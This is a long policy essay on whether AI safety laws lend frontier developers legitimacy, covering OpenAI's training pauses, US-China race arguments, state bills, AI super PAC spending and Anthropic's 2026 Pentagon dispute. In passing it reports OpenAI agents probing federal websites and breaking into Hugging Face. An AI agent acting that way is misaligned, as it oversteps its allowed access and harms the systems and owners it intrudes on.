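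On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also credited commercial competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, and called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. OpenAI had published its own perplexity scores a week earlier. In the race model, sharing such information without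 an agreement makes everyone less careful, although Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

### A constraint or an excuse

The obvious response to the July statement was that the signers could stop on their own. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky mocked them for begging the government to halt work they were doing themselves. The newsletter predicted that outsiders would take "competitive pressure" to mean that the companies don't want to stop making money while everyone else still is.

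OpenAI has twice chosen on its own to pause training. In August 2026, Altman announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it was preparing to deploy. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also moved resources into safety. The pause lasted two weeks, according to *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), and OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold afterwards. The company estimated that monitoring its models during training took about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company halted training of its latest models again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites.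 Altman and Brockman later said that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

So a developer can slow down alone, at least for a few weeks. It's less clear how much a developer loses by pausing. Altman said in August that new models were still coming soon and that only later releases would be affected, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11. The company was also so short of computing power that month that it closed its $200 subscription to new customers, and a company in that position gives up less by pausing a training run. Some readers of the August announcement suspected that "safety pause" might be a euphemism for a run that was going badly, and Liu notes that outsiders can hardly tell the difference.

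According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and its founders hold a special share that keeps them in charge, so a few slow months wouldn't bankrupt the company or let shareholders remove them. But it has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, and it could hardly pay for that without growing very fast. Anthropic created much of this pressure to grow by signing those contracts.

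The two-developer game suggests a way to tell whether competition forces a developer to race or only gives it an excuse. A developer that races only because its rival does should welcome a rule that binds both, since it would rather have 50 points than 20. A developer that uses its rival as an excuse should praise such rules in general but resist specific ones. The evidence is mixed. Amodei has called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, and Altman told reporters in July that he had discussed the need to pace AI with the White House and that OpenAI had helped to shape the employees' statement. But OpenAI also lobbied against SB 1047, and its November proposal leaves out the parts that would make it binding. The AI Daily Brief made a similar complaint about the July statement, whose signers were senior enough to have proposed a date or a first draft of the criteria.

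The employees had asked the government to build the tools for a slowdown, but state legislators want the companies to arrange one without waiting for the government. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted in September, they asked developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

Most likely, competition does stop any one developer from pausing for a year, and developers also use it to explain choices that it doesn't force on them, such as how much to spend on safety or how hard to lobby. Neither the pressure nor the way developers use it has much to do with respectability. If the developers are sincere, they want the government to hold their rivals to the same pace, and a law that only makes developers look responsible doesn't do that.

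### The national-security argument

Governments race for much the same reason as companies. The American version of the argument goes like this:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain a large military and economic advantage.
2. China is close behind and won't slow down.
3. Safety rules slow American developers.
4. Therefore safety rules put national security at risk.

Federal policy followed this reasoning closely in 2025. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, directing agencies to undo any action under the old order that got in the way of American dominance in AI. In February his vice-president, J.D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that "the AI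 future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The plan recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, but it also called for government experts to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks.

The administration and its allies also tried to block state AI laws. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on them in May 2025, and its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the state laws in court.

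Developers also use this argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI warned the government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". That December, Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that access to advanced chips was the most important factor within America's control that could let China catch up. Anthropic drew a different conclusion from OpenAI's. It wanted the government to restrict China's access to chips, which a government can do without dropping any safety rules at home.

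By 2026 the policy was less consistent. An executive order in June set an August 1 deadline for a framework for testing AI models. In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about the dangers of AI. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot and intended to stay ahead.

### Whether racing sped up when the rules went

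By most accounts the race sped up. *AI labs' all-or-nothing race leaves no time to fuss about safety* describes companies that were, if anything, accelerating after Trump took office, with investment soaring and Altman planning to spend $500 billion in America. By the summer of 2026 more than a thousand employees thought their companies might be close to automating AI research. OpenAI did slow down because its models had hacked things, but no federal rule required it to.

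If developers needed federal safety rules to look respectable enough to continue, they should have had trouble after Biden's order was revoked in January 2025, and there is no sign that they did. This counts against the strong form of dependence, but the comparison can't show much more. The order mostly required reporting, so revoking it saved developers little work and did little harm to their prestige. The technology was also changing fast for other reasons. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released two models that matched the leading American ones at a fraction of the cost, which would have frightened American developers into hurrying under any president. Other rules, including California's SB 53, also arrived while the federal ones were disappearing.

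A bigger problem with treating 2025 as a test is that developers kept official approval even as they lost some federal rules, because the president was saying publicly that their success was vital to the country. Testing whether racing depends on approval would require a period when the government withdrew both the rules and the praise.

### Chinese developers

Chinese developers answer to a different government, so they might seem to test whether companies would race without the legitimacy that American regulation provides. SB 53 does nothing for DeepSeek's reputation in Beijing, and DeepSeek races anyway. Neither DeepSeek nor its Chinese competitor Zhipu needed an American safety law to look respectable enough to continue, though their safety practices differed. Zhipu had outsiders vet its models in 2025, while DeepSeek had published no evidence of a serious attempt to check its own for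 large-scale risks.

Chinese developers need their government's approval, probably more than American developers need theirs. China requires companies to register chatbots with its internet regulator before offering them to the public. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who argues that Beijing used its crackdown on internet platforms to push big technology companies toward fields it considered more important, including AI. This suggests Chinese companies are racing partly because the state wants them to. China and the United States have very different rules, but both have encouraged their developers, so we can't learn how developers would behave without official support by comparing the two countries.

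It's also uncertain how hard China is pushing the American companies. According to Abiri, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, much of it while Biden's order was in force. *America First* argues that only one country can currently produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could slow down alone. The same people sometimes warn that China is about to overtake America and also say that it is far behind. If Trump is right that America leads by a lot, it can give up some of that lead to work on safety. If the lead is only a few months, a long American pause might hand it to China, and the United States would need Beijing's cooperation. That may be hard to get, since China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" the day before the employees published their statement.

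### Replies to this view

One reply is that the national-security argument is itself a kind of official approval. A president who presents AI as a race that America must win is telling investors, engineers and voters that frontier developers are doing something good for their country, which is what Suchman calls moral legitimacy. On this account, developers do depend on official approval, but they get it by being useful against China, not by obeying safety laws. That would support the premise of the charge but weaken the charge itself, because if the White House already vouches for the industry, California's approval can't add much. It might add more under a president who cared less about beating China, or with people who don't trust the current one.

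Governments also tend to want control over anything they consider vital to national security. Fortune (2026) reports that officials that year made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because its capabilities resembled those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models. The government stepped in because the model was powerful, not because OpenAI was out of favor. The same security concerns that encourage companies to build stronger models can therefore also stop them from selling those models freely. Such restrictions may do less to slow the race itself, since a company that can't release a model widely can still use it to develop the next one.

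Abiri argues that removing safety rules to gain a security advantage makes a country less secure. The case for removing them assumes that a lead in AI lasts, that rules slow developers down a lot, and that the extra speed improves security more than the rules would have. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false. AI capabilities spread within months, so a country gives up lasting protection for a brief advantage. Well-designed rules can reduce uncertainty and help companies develop, and Abiri cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. Unregulated models could help hostile states and terrorists with cyberattacks, propaganda and biological weapons, and a country might eventually deploy a system that it can't control.

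The point about uncontrolled systems looks stronger after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The point about short leads is less convincing, because a government that expects to lose its lead within months may conclude that it must develop AI faster. The comparison with environmental rules is also rather loose, since a car maker that spends an extra year on cleaner engines doesn't usually expect a rival to take the whole market during that year. But the argument matters here even if Abiri is wrong on some points. If racing depends on governments believing that safety rules would make them lose, then changing that belief could slow the race even if nobody's opinion of the companies changed.

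## The view that developers need permission but not respectability

The officials who delayed GPT-5.6 were worried about what the model could do, and OpenAI's reputation had little to do with their decision. Cases like this suggest a view somewhere between the first two. A government can slow or stop a developer by withholding something the developer needs, but its good opinion helps very little.

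Governments can withhold several things from a developer, and some matter much more than others. A developer that can't buy advanced chips will soon struggle to train larger models, and the United States would have similar power if it required a license to train. Losing a market hurts a developer more slowly. An order like the one of June 2026, which cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, takes customers away but doesn't forbid the developer to train its next model. Losing a government contract does even less harm, because other customers can replace the money.

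If this view is right, the sensitivity of racing to legitimacy in the formula for the charge is close to zero, but the government can make the delay as long as it likes. SB 53 would then have almost no effect on the race in either direction, while a strict licensing law would slow it even if the law made every licensed developer look very respectable.

The charge runs together two questions that this view keeps apart. One is whether a law slows racing, and the other is whether it flatters the companies. All four combinations are possible:

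| | Flatters developers | Doesn't flatter them |
|---|---|---|
| **Slows racing** | Licenses that depend on strict safety tests | An order cutting off chips |
| **Barely slows racing** | A disclosure law such as SB 53 | A confidential register of large training runs |

Licensing is awkward for critics of legitimization. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly argued in 2023 for licensing the most powerful models. A license would have certified a developer's good behavior better than anything in SB 53, but it would also have let the state refuse permission. Critics who object to anything that makes developers look respectable have to oppose licensing, while those who think only permission matters can support it even if it improves developers' reputations.

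Dickens comes close to this view. He expects export controls on chips to slow AI development abroad, and thinks publishing safety frameworks achieves little. His list of the downsides of weak laws doesn't include making the companies look respectable. But he doesn't say respectability is worthless, so it would be unfair to credit him with the whole view. MIRI's proposed "off switch" relies on the claim that developers need permission, which is compatible with thinking that reputation matters too.

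Developers may need respectability to keep their permission. A senator deciding whether to restrict a company will probably ask whether it seems responsible. The view is therefore most plausible where governments decide on other grounds, such as fear of what a model can do or a wish to stay ahead of China. It is less plausible in a state legislature, where a company's image may affect votes on a bill.

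### What a lobbying position can reveal

Developers presumably have some idea of what they need from governments, so their lobbying is a rough test of this view. A bill can benefit a company by making it look respectable, making the rules clearer or preventing something worse. It can also cost the company money and restrict what it can do. A purely self-interested company will back the bill if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

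Outsiders can see whether a company supports a bill, but not how it weighed the benefits and drawbacks. Suppose a bill would set two companies back 2 points each. The first expects to gain 3 points of respectability from it. The second expects no respectability, but expects to gain 3 points by avoiding a stricter bill. Both come out 1 point ahead, so both will send the governor the same letter of support.

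The familiar pattern of companies backing disclosure laws while fighting binding limits is therefore weaker evidence of a search for legitimacy than it seems. It fits the legitimization charge, but a company that cared nothing for respectability might do the same, because a law that imposes almost no burden is worth backing for a small gain in clarity. Opposition to even the least demanding rules would be better evidence of how much a company values respectability, since it would mean that respectability was worth less to the company than avoiding a little paperwork. Support for bills that impose real constraints is also informative, because the company must be getting something in return.

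### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have been costly. According to CSIS, it would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and placed duties on auditors and operators of computing clusters. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, on August 21, 2024, that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic had asked for large changes in July, including less power for the state to sue before harm had occurred. After Wiener made many of the changes, Amodei wrote to Newsom, also on August 21, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the bill a few days later.

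Google and Meta, like OpenAI, evidently thought the constraints outweighed any gain in respectability. Anthropic became more favorable only after the constraints were loosened, which suggests that they mattered to it too.

SB 53 required much less, and the companies resisted it less. Anthropic endorsed it on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it, and in August had asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. This suggests that OpenAI did not badly want California's approval, although the EU code would have given it another kind of legitimacy. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025 and later removed it.

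New York's RAISE Act was tougher in its first version. Salib (2025) writes in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* that developers would have had to take "appropriate" safeguards against disasters, and the state's attorney general could have sued them for $10 million to $30 million. In June 2025, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who then led its policy work, complained that the definitions were vague, that 72 hours was too short for reporting incidents, and that the state could impose multi-million-dollar fines for technical violations, which might hurt smaller companies. He wanted state bills to cover only transparency. The bill's author replied that it applied only to companies spending over $100 million on computing for a final training run, and that courts usually reserve maximum fines for severe violations. The 72-hour deadline came from the financial industry's rules for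 reporting cyberattacks.

New York's legislators also dropped a requirement for outside evaluation, after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support when Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after she and the legislature had agreed on changes.

Salib was writing about legal commentators, not companies, but his point also applies to Clark's complaints. Every law has some vague terms, every regulator is short of resources, and a given fine hurts a small firm more than a large one. These objections fit almost any bill, so they are weak evidence of which bill the objector would accept. The laws the companies eventually accepted are better evidence, and in New York they accepted one much closer to California's.

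### OpenAI's two bills in Illinois

In 2026 OpenAI supported two very different bills in Illinois. The first, SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability for catastrophes caused by their models, in return for some disclosure. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, OpenAI's witness warned legislators about "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", while Anthropic opposed the bill. One critic told Fortune (2026) that developers would get nearly total protection in exchange for a very weak disclosure requirement. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company strongly supported transparency, and pointed to its work with California and New York lawmakers on those states' safety laws.

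That answer is good evidence for part of the charge. OpenAI cited two modest laws to support its request for legal protection in a third state, and it had declined to endorse one of them, SB 53, before it passed. The answer doesn't show that any legislator in Illinois was impressed. Under SB 3444, a developer that met the conditions would have been protected whatever anyone thought of it. If states pass laws like this, disclosure will bring developers a concrete benefit, and critics won't need to argue about reputation.

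The second bill, SB 315, is the state's safety law. Its sponsors announced it in May, and Schweikert's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (2026) reported that industry lobbyists had urged lawmakers to work toward a "de facto" national standard. OpenAI and Anthropic had both hired lobbyists in the state capital, according to Capitol News Illinois, and OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, publicly backed the bill. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. It is the first state law to make large developers hire outside auditors, a requirement close to one that legislators had removed from the bills in California and New York (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026).

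OpenAI therefore doesn't oppose all binding rules. It might have accepted the audits to look responsible, especially in a year when its agents were causing alarm. But the reason O'Leary gave was that Illinois, California and New York together were creating something like a national standard while Congress did nothing. For a company that operates in every state, one set of rules with audits may be cheaper to follow than several without them. An audit is also a much smaller burden than the shutdown requirement in SB 1047.

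### Overriding the states

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for federal preemption, which would override state AI laws. In return, developers would cooperate voluntarily with the federal government. Amodei called that spring's proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation too blunt, and Anthropic then published its own proposed rules. According to CSIS, Anthropic meant them for legislators at any level and limited them to the largest developers, but left out the security requirements that appeared in every other framework CSIS compared.

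Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the industry usually defends preemption by arguing that fifty sets of rules would slow development and help China. Salib answered this argument in June 2025, saying that no state yet had a law aimed at catastrophic AI risk, so there was no patchwork of state laws to prevent, and that later states could copy the first one. Something like this copying has since happened in California, New York and Illinois.

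Preempting state laws without setting federal rules would leave developers with nothing to comply with, and so no way to earn respectability by complying. A company that asks for this must care more about avoiding rules than about respectability. A request for a federal standard to replace state laws is harder to interpret, because the standard would reduce the number of rules but also let developers say they comply with a law from Congress, which is probably worth more to them than complying with one from California. OpenAI's 2025 request was closer to the first kind. By April 2026 it was telling Fortune that it hoped the state laws would inform a national framework, so it had moved toward the second, perhaps because the states had passed their laws anyway.

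### Campaign money in 2026

The companies and their investors also tried to influence who would write the next laws. They did much of this through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they act independently of the candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies and a few rich individuals gave over $180 million to super PACs and related nonprofits before the midterm elections. Only part of that money went to races for Congress, where AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited by Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

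The two main networks were Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million between them, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Public First wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave at least $20 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

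By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, more than two-fifths of it to support or oppose Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

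Leading the Future named Bores as its first target in November 2025, before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. It was still opposing him in the June primary, although New York had softened the act by then and a seat in Congress would have given him no say over state law. Donors who valued the respectability that a mild safety law brings would have had little reason to keep opposing its author. More likely they wanted to keep him out of federal lawmaking and discourage other politicians from writing strict laws. Sledge describes the strategy, which came from the cryptocurrency industry, as building a huge fund to punish candidates who support unwelcome regulation and reward friendly ones in both parties. This fits the view that permission matters most, because the donors were spending to influence legislators' actions rather than their opinions of the companies.

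The super PACs' advertising also fits this view. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, describes one ad that praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Ads like these could help elect a friendly legislator but could do nothing for AI's reputation. But the super PACs may also have wanted a better reputation and concluded that they couldn't buy one, because AI was so unpopular by then that praising it might have lost votes.

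That unpopularity is a problem for the view. Leading the Future largely withdrew after the primaries. By October 26 it had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races, although it had $34 million in the bank. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign-finance watchdog, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data center construction. In South Carolina, a super PAC in the Leading the Future network and another that supports data centers spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. In October Altman said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

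If voters dislike an industry enough, politicians may stop wanting its help, and the industry then finds it harder to get the laws it wants. A bad reputation can therefore make it harder for developers to get permission. But developers were hurt by their reputation with voters, which complying with SB 53 since January had evidently not repaired. This suggests that respect matters at least somewhat, though it gives little support to the idea that developers gain respect from a modest safety law.

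### Whose money it was

Leading the Future doesn't speak for all frontier developers, or officially for any of them. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many AI startups and may worry about rules that OpenAI would barely notice. Brockman said he gave in a personal capacity, and OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* states that the company did not direct the group and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* questions this account and reports that employees had pressed the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, about the relationship at a tense meeting in May.

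A group of employees said in July that they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future. Inc. (2026) reports that the Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, compared with nearly $76 million for Leading the Future's main super PAC.

Leading the Future had expected a second $25 million from the Brockmans in 2026, but it never came. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told staff in June that he felt terrible about how distracting the group had become and did not plan to give more. The Guardrails Alliance attributed his decision to pressure from inside and outside the company. If that is right, Brockman gave up a chance to influence the law partly because of what his own employees thought, which is hard to reconcile with the view that developers need only permission.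 But the opinion that mattered was the staff's, and they were bothered that their company's leaders seemed to be blocking regulation. Complying with a modest law wouldn't obviously have satisfied them.

### Other reasons to back a law

Anthropic has been friendlier to safety laws than OpenAI, perhaps because it values respectability more. It presents itself as the careful developer, so customers who chose it for that reason would notice if it fought every safety bill. But Anthropic may also expect compliance to cost it less, because it already does much of what the laws require, or hope that the rules will burden its rivals more.

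Anthropic may also think the laws are right. It opposed SB 3444, which would have protected it and other developers from lawsuits. A company that gives up legal protection is either acting on principle or giving up a good deal for its reputation, and outsiders can't tell which. OpenAI deserves the same benefit of the doubt. CSIS cautions that companies that prefer light rules don't necessarily want less safety, since they may want to choose methods that suit their own products.

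The sums are small for this industry. Campaign Legal Center notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth close to $1 trillion. A law that raised OpenAI's value by one hundredth of one percent would be worth $100 million to its owners, more than the AI super PACs spent in total on races for Congress. So the spending shows that donors thought the rules mattered at least a little, but it can't show that they thought strict rules would stop the race.

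Lobbying and donations show what people expect a law to do, and those expectations can be wrong. OpenAI could have overestimated how much SB 1047 would slow it down, and Anthropic could have endorsed SB 53 hoping for respect from investors and customers that never came. Leading the Future's donors thought they were buying influence, but in South Carolina the opposing candidate campaigned on a nickname inspired by their money.

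## Developers that lost official favour in 2026

Anthropic lost official approval twice in 2026, which offers a more direct test of whether developers need it. In February and March the Trump administration called the company a danger to national security, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred military contractors from using them in defense work. In June the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give foreigners access to its two newest models, and the company had to switch them off for everyone.

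The first action took away official favour and some contracts but left Anthropic free to train models and sell them to almost anyone else. The second withdrew permission to deploy two models. If developers depend heavily on official favour, the first action should have done serious damage. If they need only permission, the first should have done a little damage and the second a lot.

### The Pentagon's label

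Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers, but it still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in January the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept such a term by February 27. The company refused on February 26.

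On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's software, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms from hostile countries. Hegseth wrote on social media that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Such a rule would be "a death blow", said Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* (2026). Amazon, Google and Nvidia all sell to the military, and Anthropic could hardly train models without their chips and data centers.

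The rule that followed was much narrower. Anthropic received its formal notice on March 4, and two days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. According to O'Brien and Toropin's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (2026), Amodei said the notice covered only customers who used Claude as a direct part of their military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers reached the same conclusion, so Microsoft kept working with Anthropic on everything else. Lockheed Martin said it would look to other suppliers and expected "minimal impacts". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reports that Palantir, another military contractor, had to stop using Claude in Maven, a system the military was using in its Iran campaign. The Treasury and the General Services Administration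 also said they would stop doing business with Anthropic.

The US government accounted for very little of Anthropic's revenue. The company's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, but Bloomberg found that the Pentagon had paid only $2 million of it in 2025. Anthropic's first deal with the State Department was worth $19,000. The company's annual revenue run rate, which is roughly its latest monthly sales multiplied by twelve, was then $14 billion. Even if the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million in one year, that would have been less than 1.5 percent of Anthropic's sales.

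The larger danger was that other customers would leave. Anthropic's executives told the court in written statements in March that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by hundreds of millions of dollars, or by several billion if they scared off companies outside the defense industry. The executives had a reason to emphasize the damage, because a company asking a judge to block a government action before trial has to show that waiting would cause it serious harm.

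### Customers and revenue after the label

Most customers seem to have stayed with Anthropic. Google's vice-president of engineering, Brian Delahunty, said he had no plans to change anything in his area, according to Axios' *Tech companies aren't slowing relationships with Anthropic*. Several Fortune 500 companies also told Axios they were not changing their contracts. Ramp, which handles business spending, found a surge in the share of firms choosing Anthropic over OpenAI for their first AI contract.

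In the months before the label, Anthropic's revenue run rate more than doubled from its late 2025 level, to almost $20 billion by early March. It more than doubled again after the label, reaching $47 billion in May (Fortune, 2026). Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May.

These figures count strongly against the idea that a frontier developer needs the government's favour to survive. But they can't show that the label cost Anthropic nothing, because demand for its products was already surging and nobody can observe what it would have earned if the Pentagon had left it alone.

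A rough calculation shows how easily a real loss could go unnoticed. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, gives revenue of $4.7 billion for the first quarter, $11.6 billion for the second and $16.8 billion for the third, a total of $33.1 billion. If the label had cost the company $3 billion over those nine months, a figure in the range its executives feared, it would have reduced revenue by about 8 percent, from $36.1 billion. Revenue grew by about 3 percent a week between the second and third quarters, so an 8 percent shortfall would put the company about three weeks behind.

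So the executives could have been right about losing billions even though sales soared. But a three-week delay in revenue needn't delay research by three weeks. According to Williams, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies outside banking that held more cash than Anthropic at the end of June. A company with that much cash can lose a few billion dollars of sales and still pay for its next training run. If open hostility from the president and the secretary of war delays a developer by only a few weeks, the slightly better image it gets from complying with SB 53 probably saves it much less time than that.

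### Why customers stayed

One reason is that Claude is hard to replace. Bret Greenstein of the consulting firm West Monroe told Axios that customers would find it a big job to remove a tool they had built into so much of their software. A few months of sales could therefore understate the harm to Anthropic, since a worried customer might keep its current contract and choose another supplier next time. Ramp's figures on first-time buyers are more useful here, because those firms had no existing tool to remove and were still choosing Anthropic.

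Some of the public also supported Anthropic. In the week of the formal notice, more than a million people signed up for Claude every day, and it became the top AI app in more than 20 countries, according to O'Brien and Toropin. Within hours of the February order, OpenAI had announced a deal to replace Anthropic in classified military work. It later had to amend the terms, and Altman said he shouldn't have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

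The episode is hard to use against the legitimization charge because Anthropic lost the government's respect but gained that of many other people, who thought it was behaving responsibly. Looking responsible may bring a developer customers, as the charge supposes. If so, those customers didn't need an official to vouch for Anthropic, and some of them liked it better because officials were attacking it. The sign-ups also matter less than they seem to, since Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses.

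Hegseth wanted Anthropic to drop restrictions it had imposed on itself. He never accused it of breaking a safety law, and Anthropic kept complying with SB 53 throughout the quarrel. It therefore lost the favor of the president and the Pentagon, but not its regulatory legitimacy in the strict sense. A developer that investigators caught hiding dangerous test results would lose a different kind of approval, and its customers might be much less forgiving.

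The government also singled out Anthropic. OpenAI, Google and xAI all stood to take over its government work, so, as in the two-developer game, the race would have continued even if Anthropic had collapsed. We could learn whether the whole race depends on official favour only if the government turned against all the leading developers at once, and in 2026 it was still encouraging most of them.

### Two courts, two explanations

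The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts, as it explained in its brief for the Washington case (Anthropic, 2026). The judges in the two courts disagreed with each other.

| | Case in California | Case in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| **Law the Pentagon used** | Section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
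| **First ruling** | March 26: the judge blocked the label | April 8: the judges left the label in place |
| **Main ruling** | August 27: the government acted illegally | September 25: the government acted lawfully, by two votes to one |
| **Next step** | The ruling was still in effect in late September | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" in criticizing them. According to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), she saw no basis for believing the company would sabotage its own model. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that her order permanently barred the administration from enforcing its measures to cut Anthropic off from the federal government.

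In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority accepted the government's explanation for designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and Anthropic and the government had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation. The majority concluded that the Pentagon couldn't be sure Claude would work when needed. It also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, and rejected the argument that the Pentagon was punishing the company for supporting AI regulation. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement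 of restrictions" is not a supply-chain risk under the law.

The disagreement bears on whether permission and respect can be separated. If Lin is right, Anthropic lost contracts because powerful people disliked it, so a developer that loses official respect may soon lose other things. Amodei had written much the same in a memo to staff that later leaked, blaming the company's failure to donate to Trump or praise him, though he apologized for the memo's tone. If the Washington majority is right, the Pentagon stopped buying a product because of the terms attached to it, and the company's image had little to do with the decision.

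Lin's first ruling also weakens the test. It blocked one of the two labels and Trump's order to the agencies less than a month after they began, so Anthropic grew under a court's protection for most of the spring. Contractors still couldn't use Claude in defense work, because the Washington court had left the other label in force. The judges there thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But they called this "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", MeriTalk reported, and gave more weight to the military's needs during a war.

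In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full D.C. Circuit to take up Anthropic's case, because that court has overturned similar rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been replacing Anthropic's models. By mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off them, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*.

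### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then reported a security weakness in Fable to the government.

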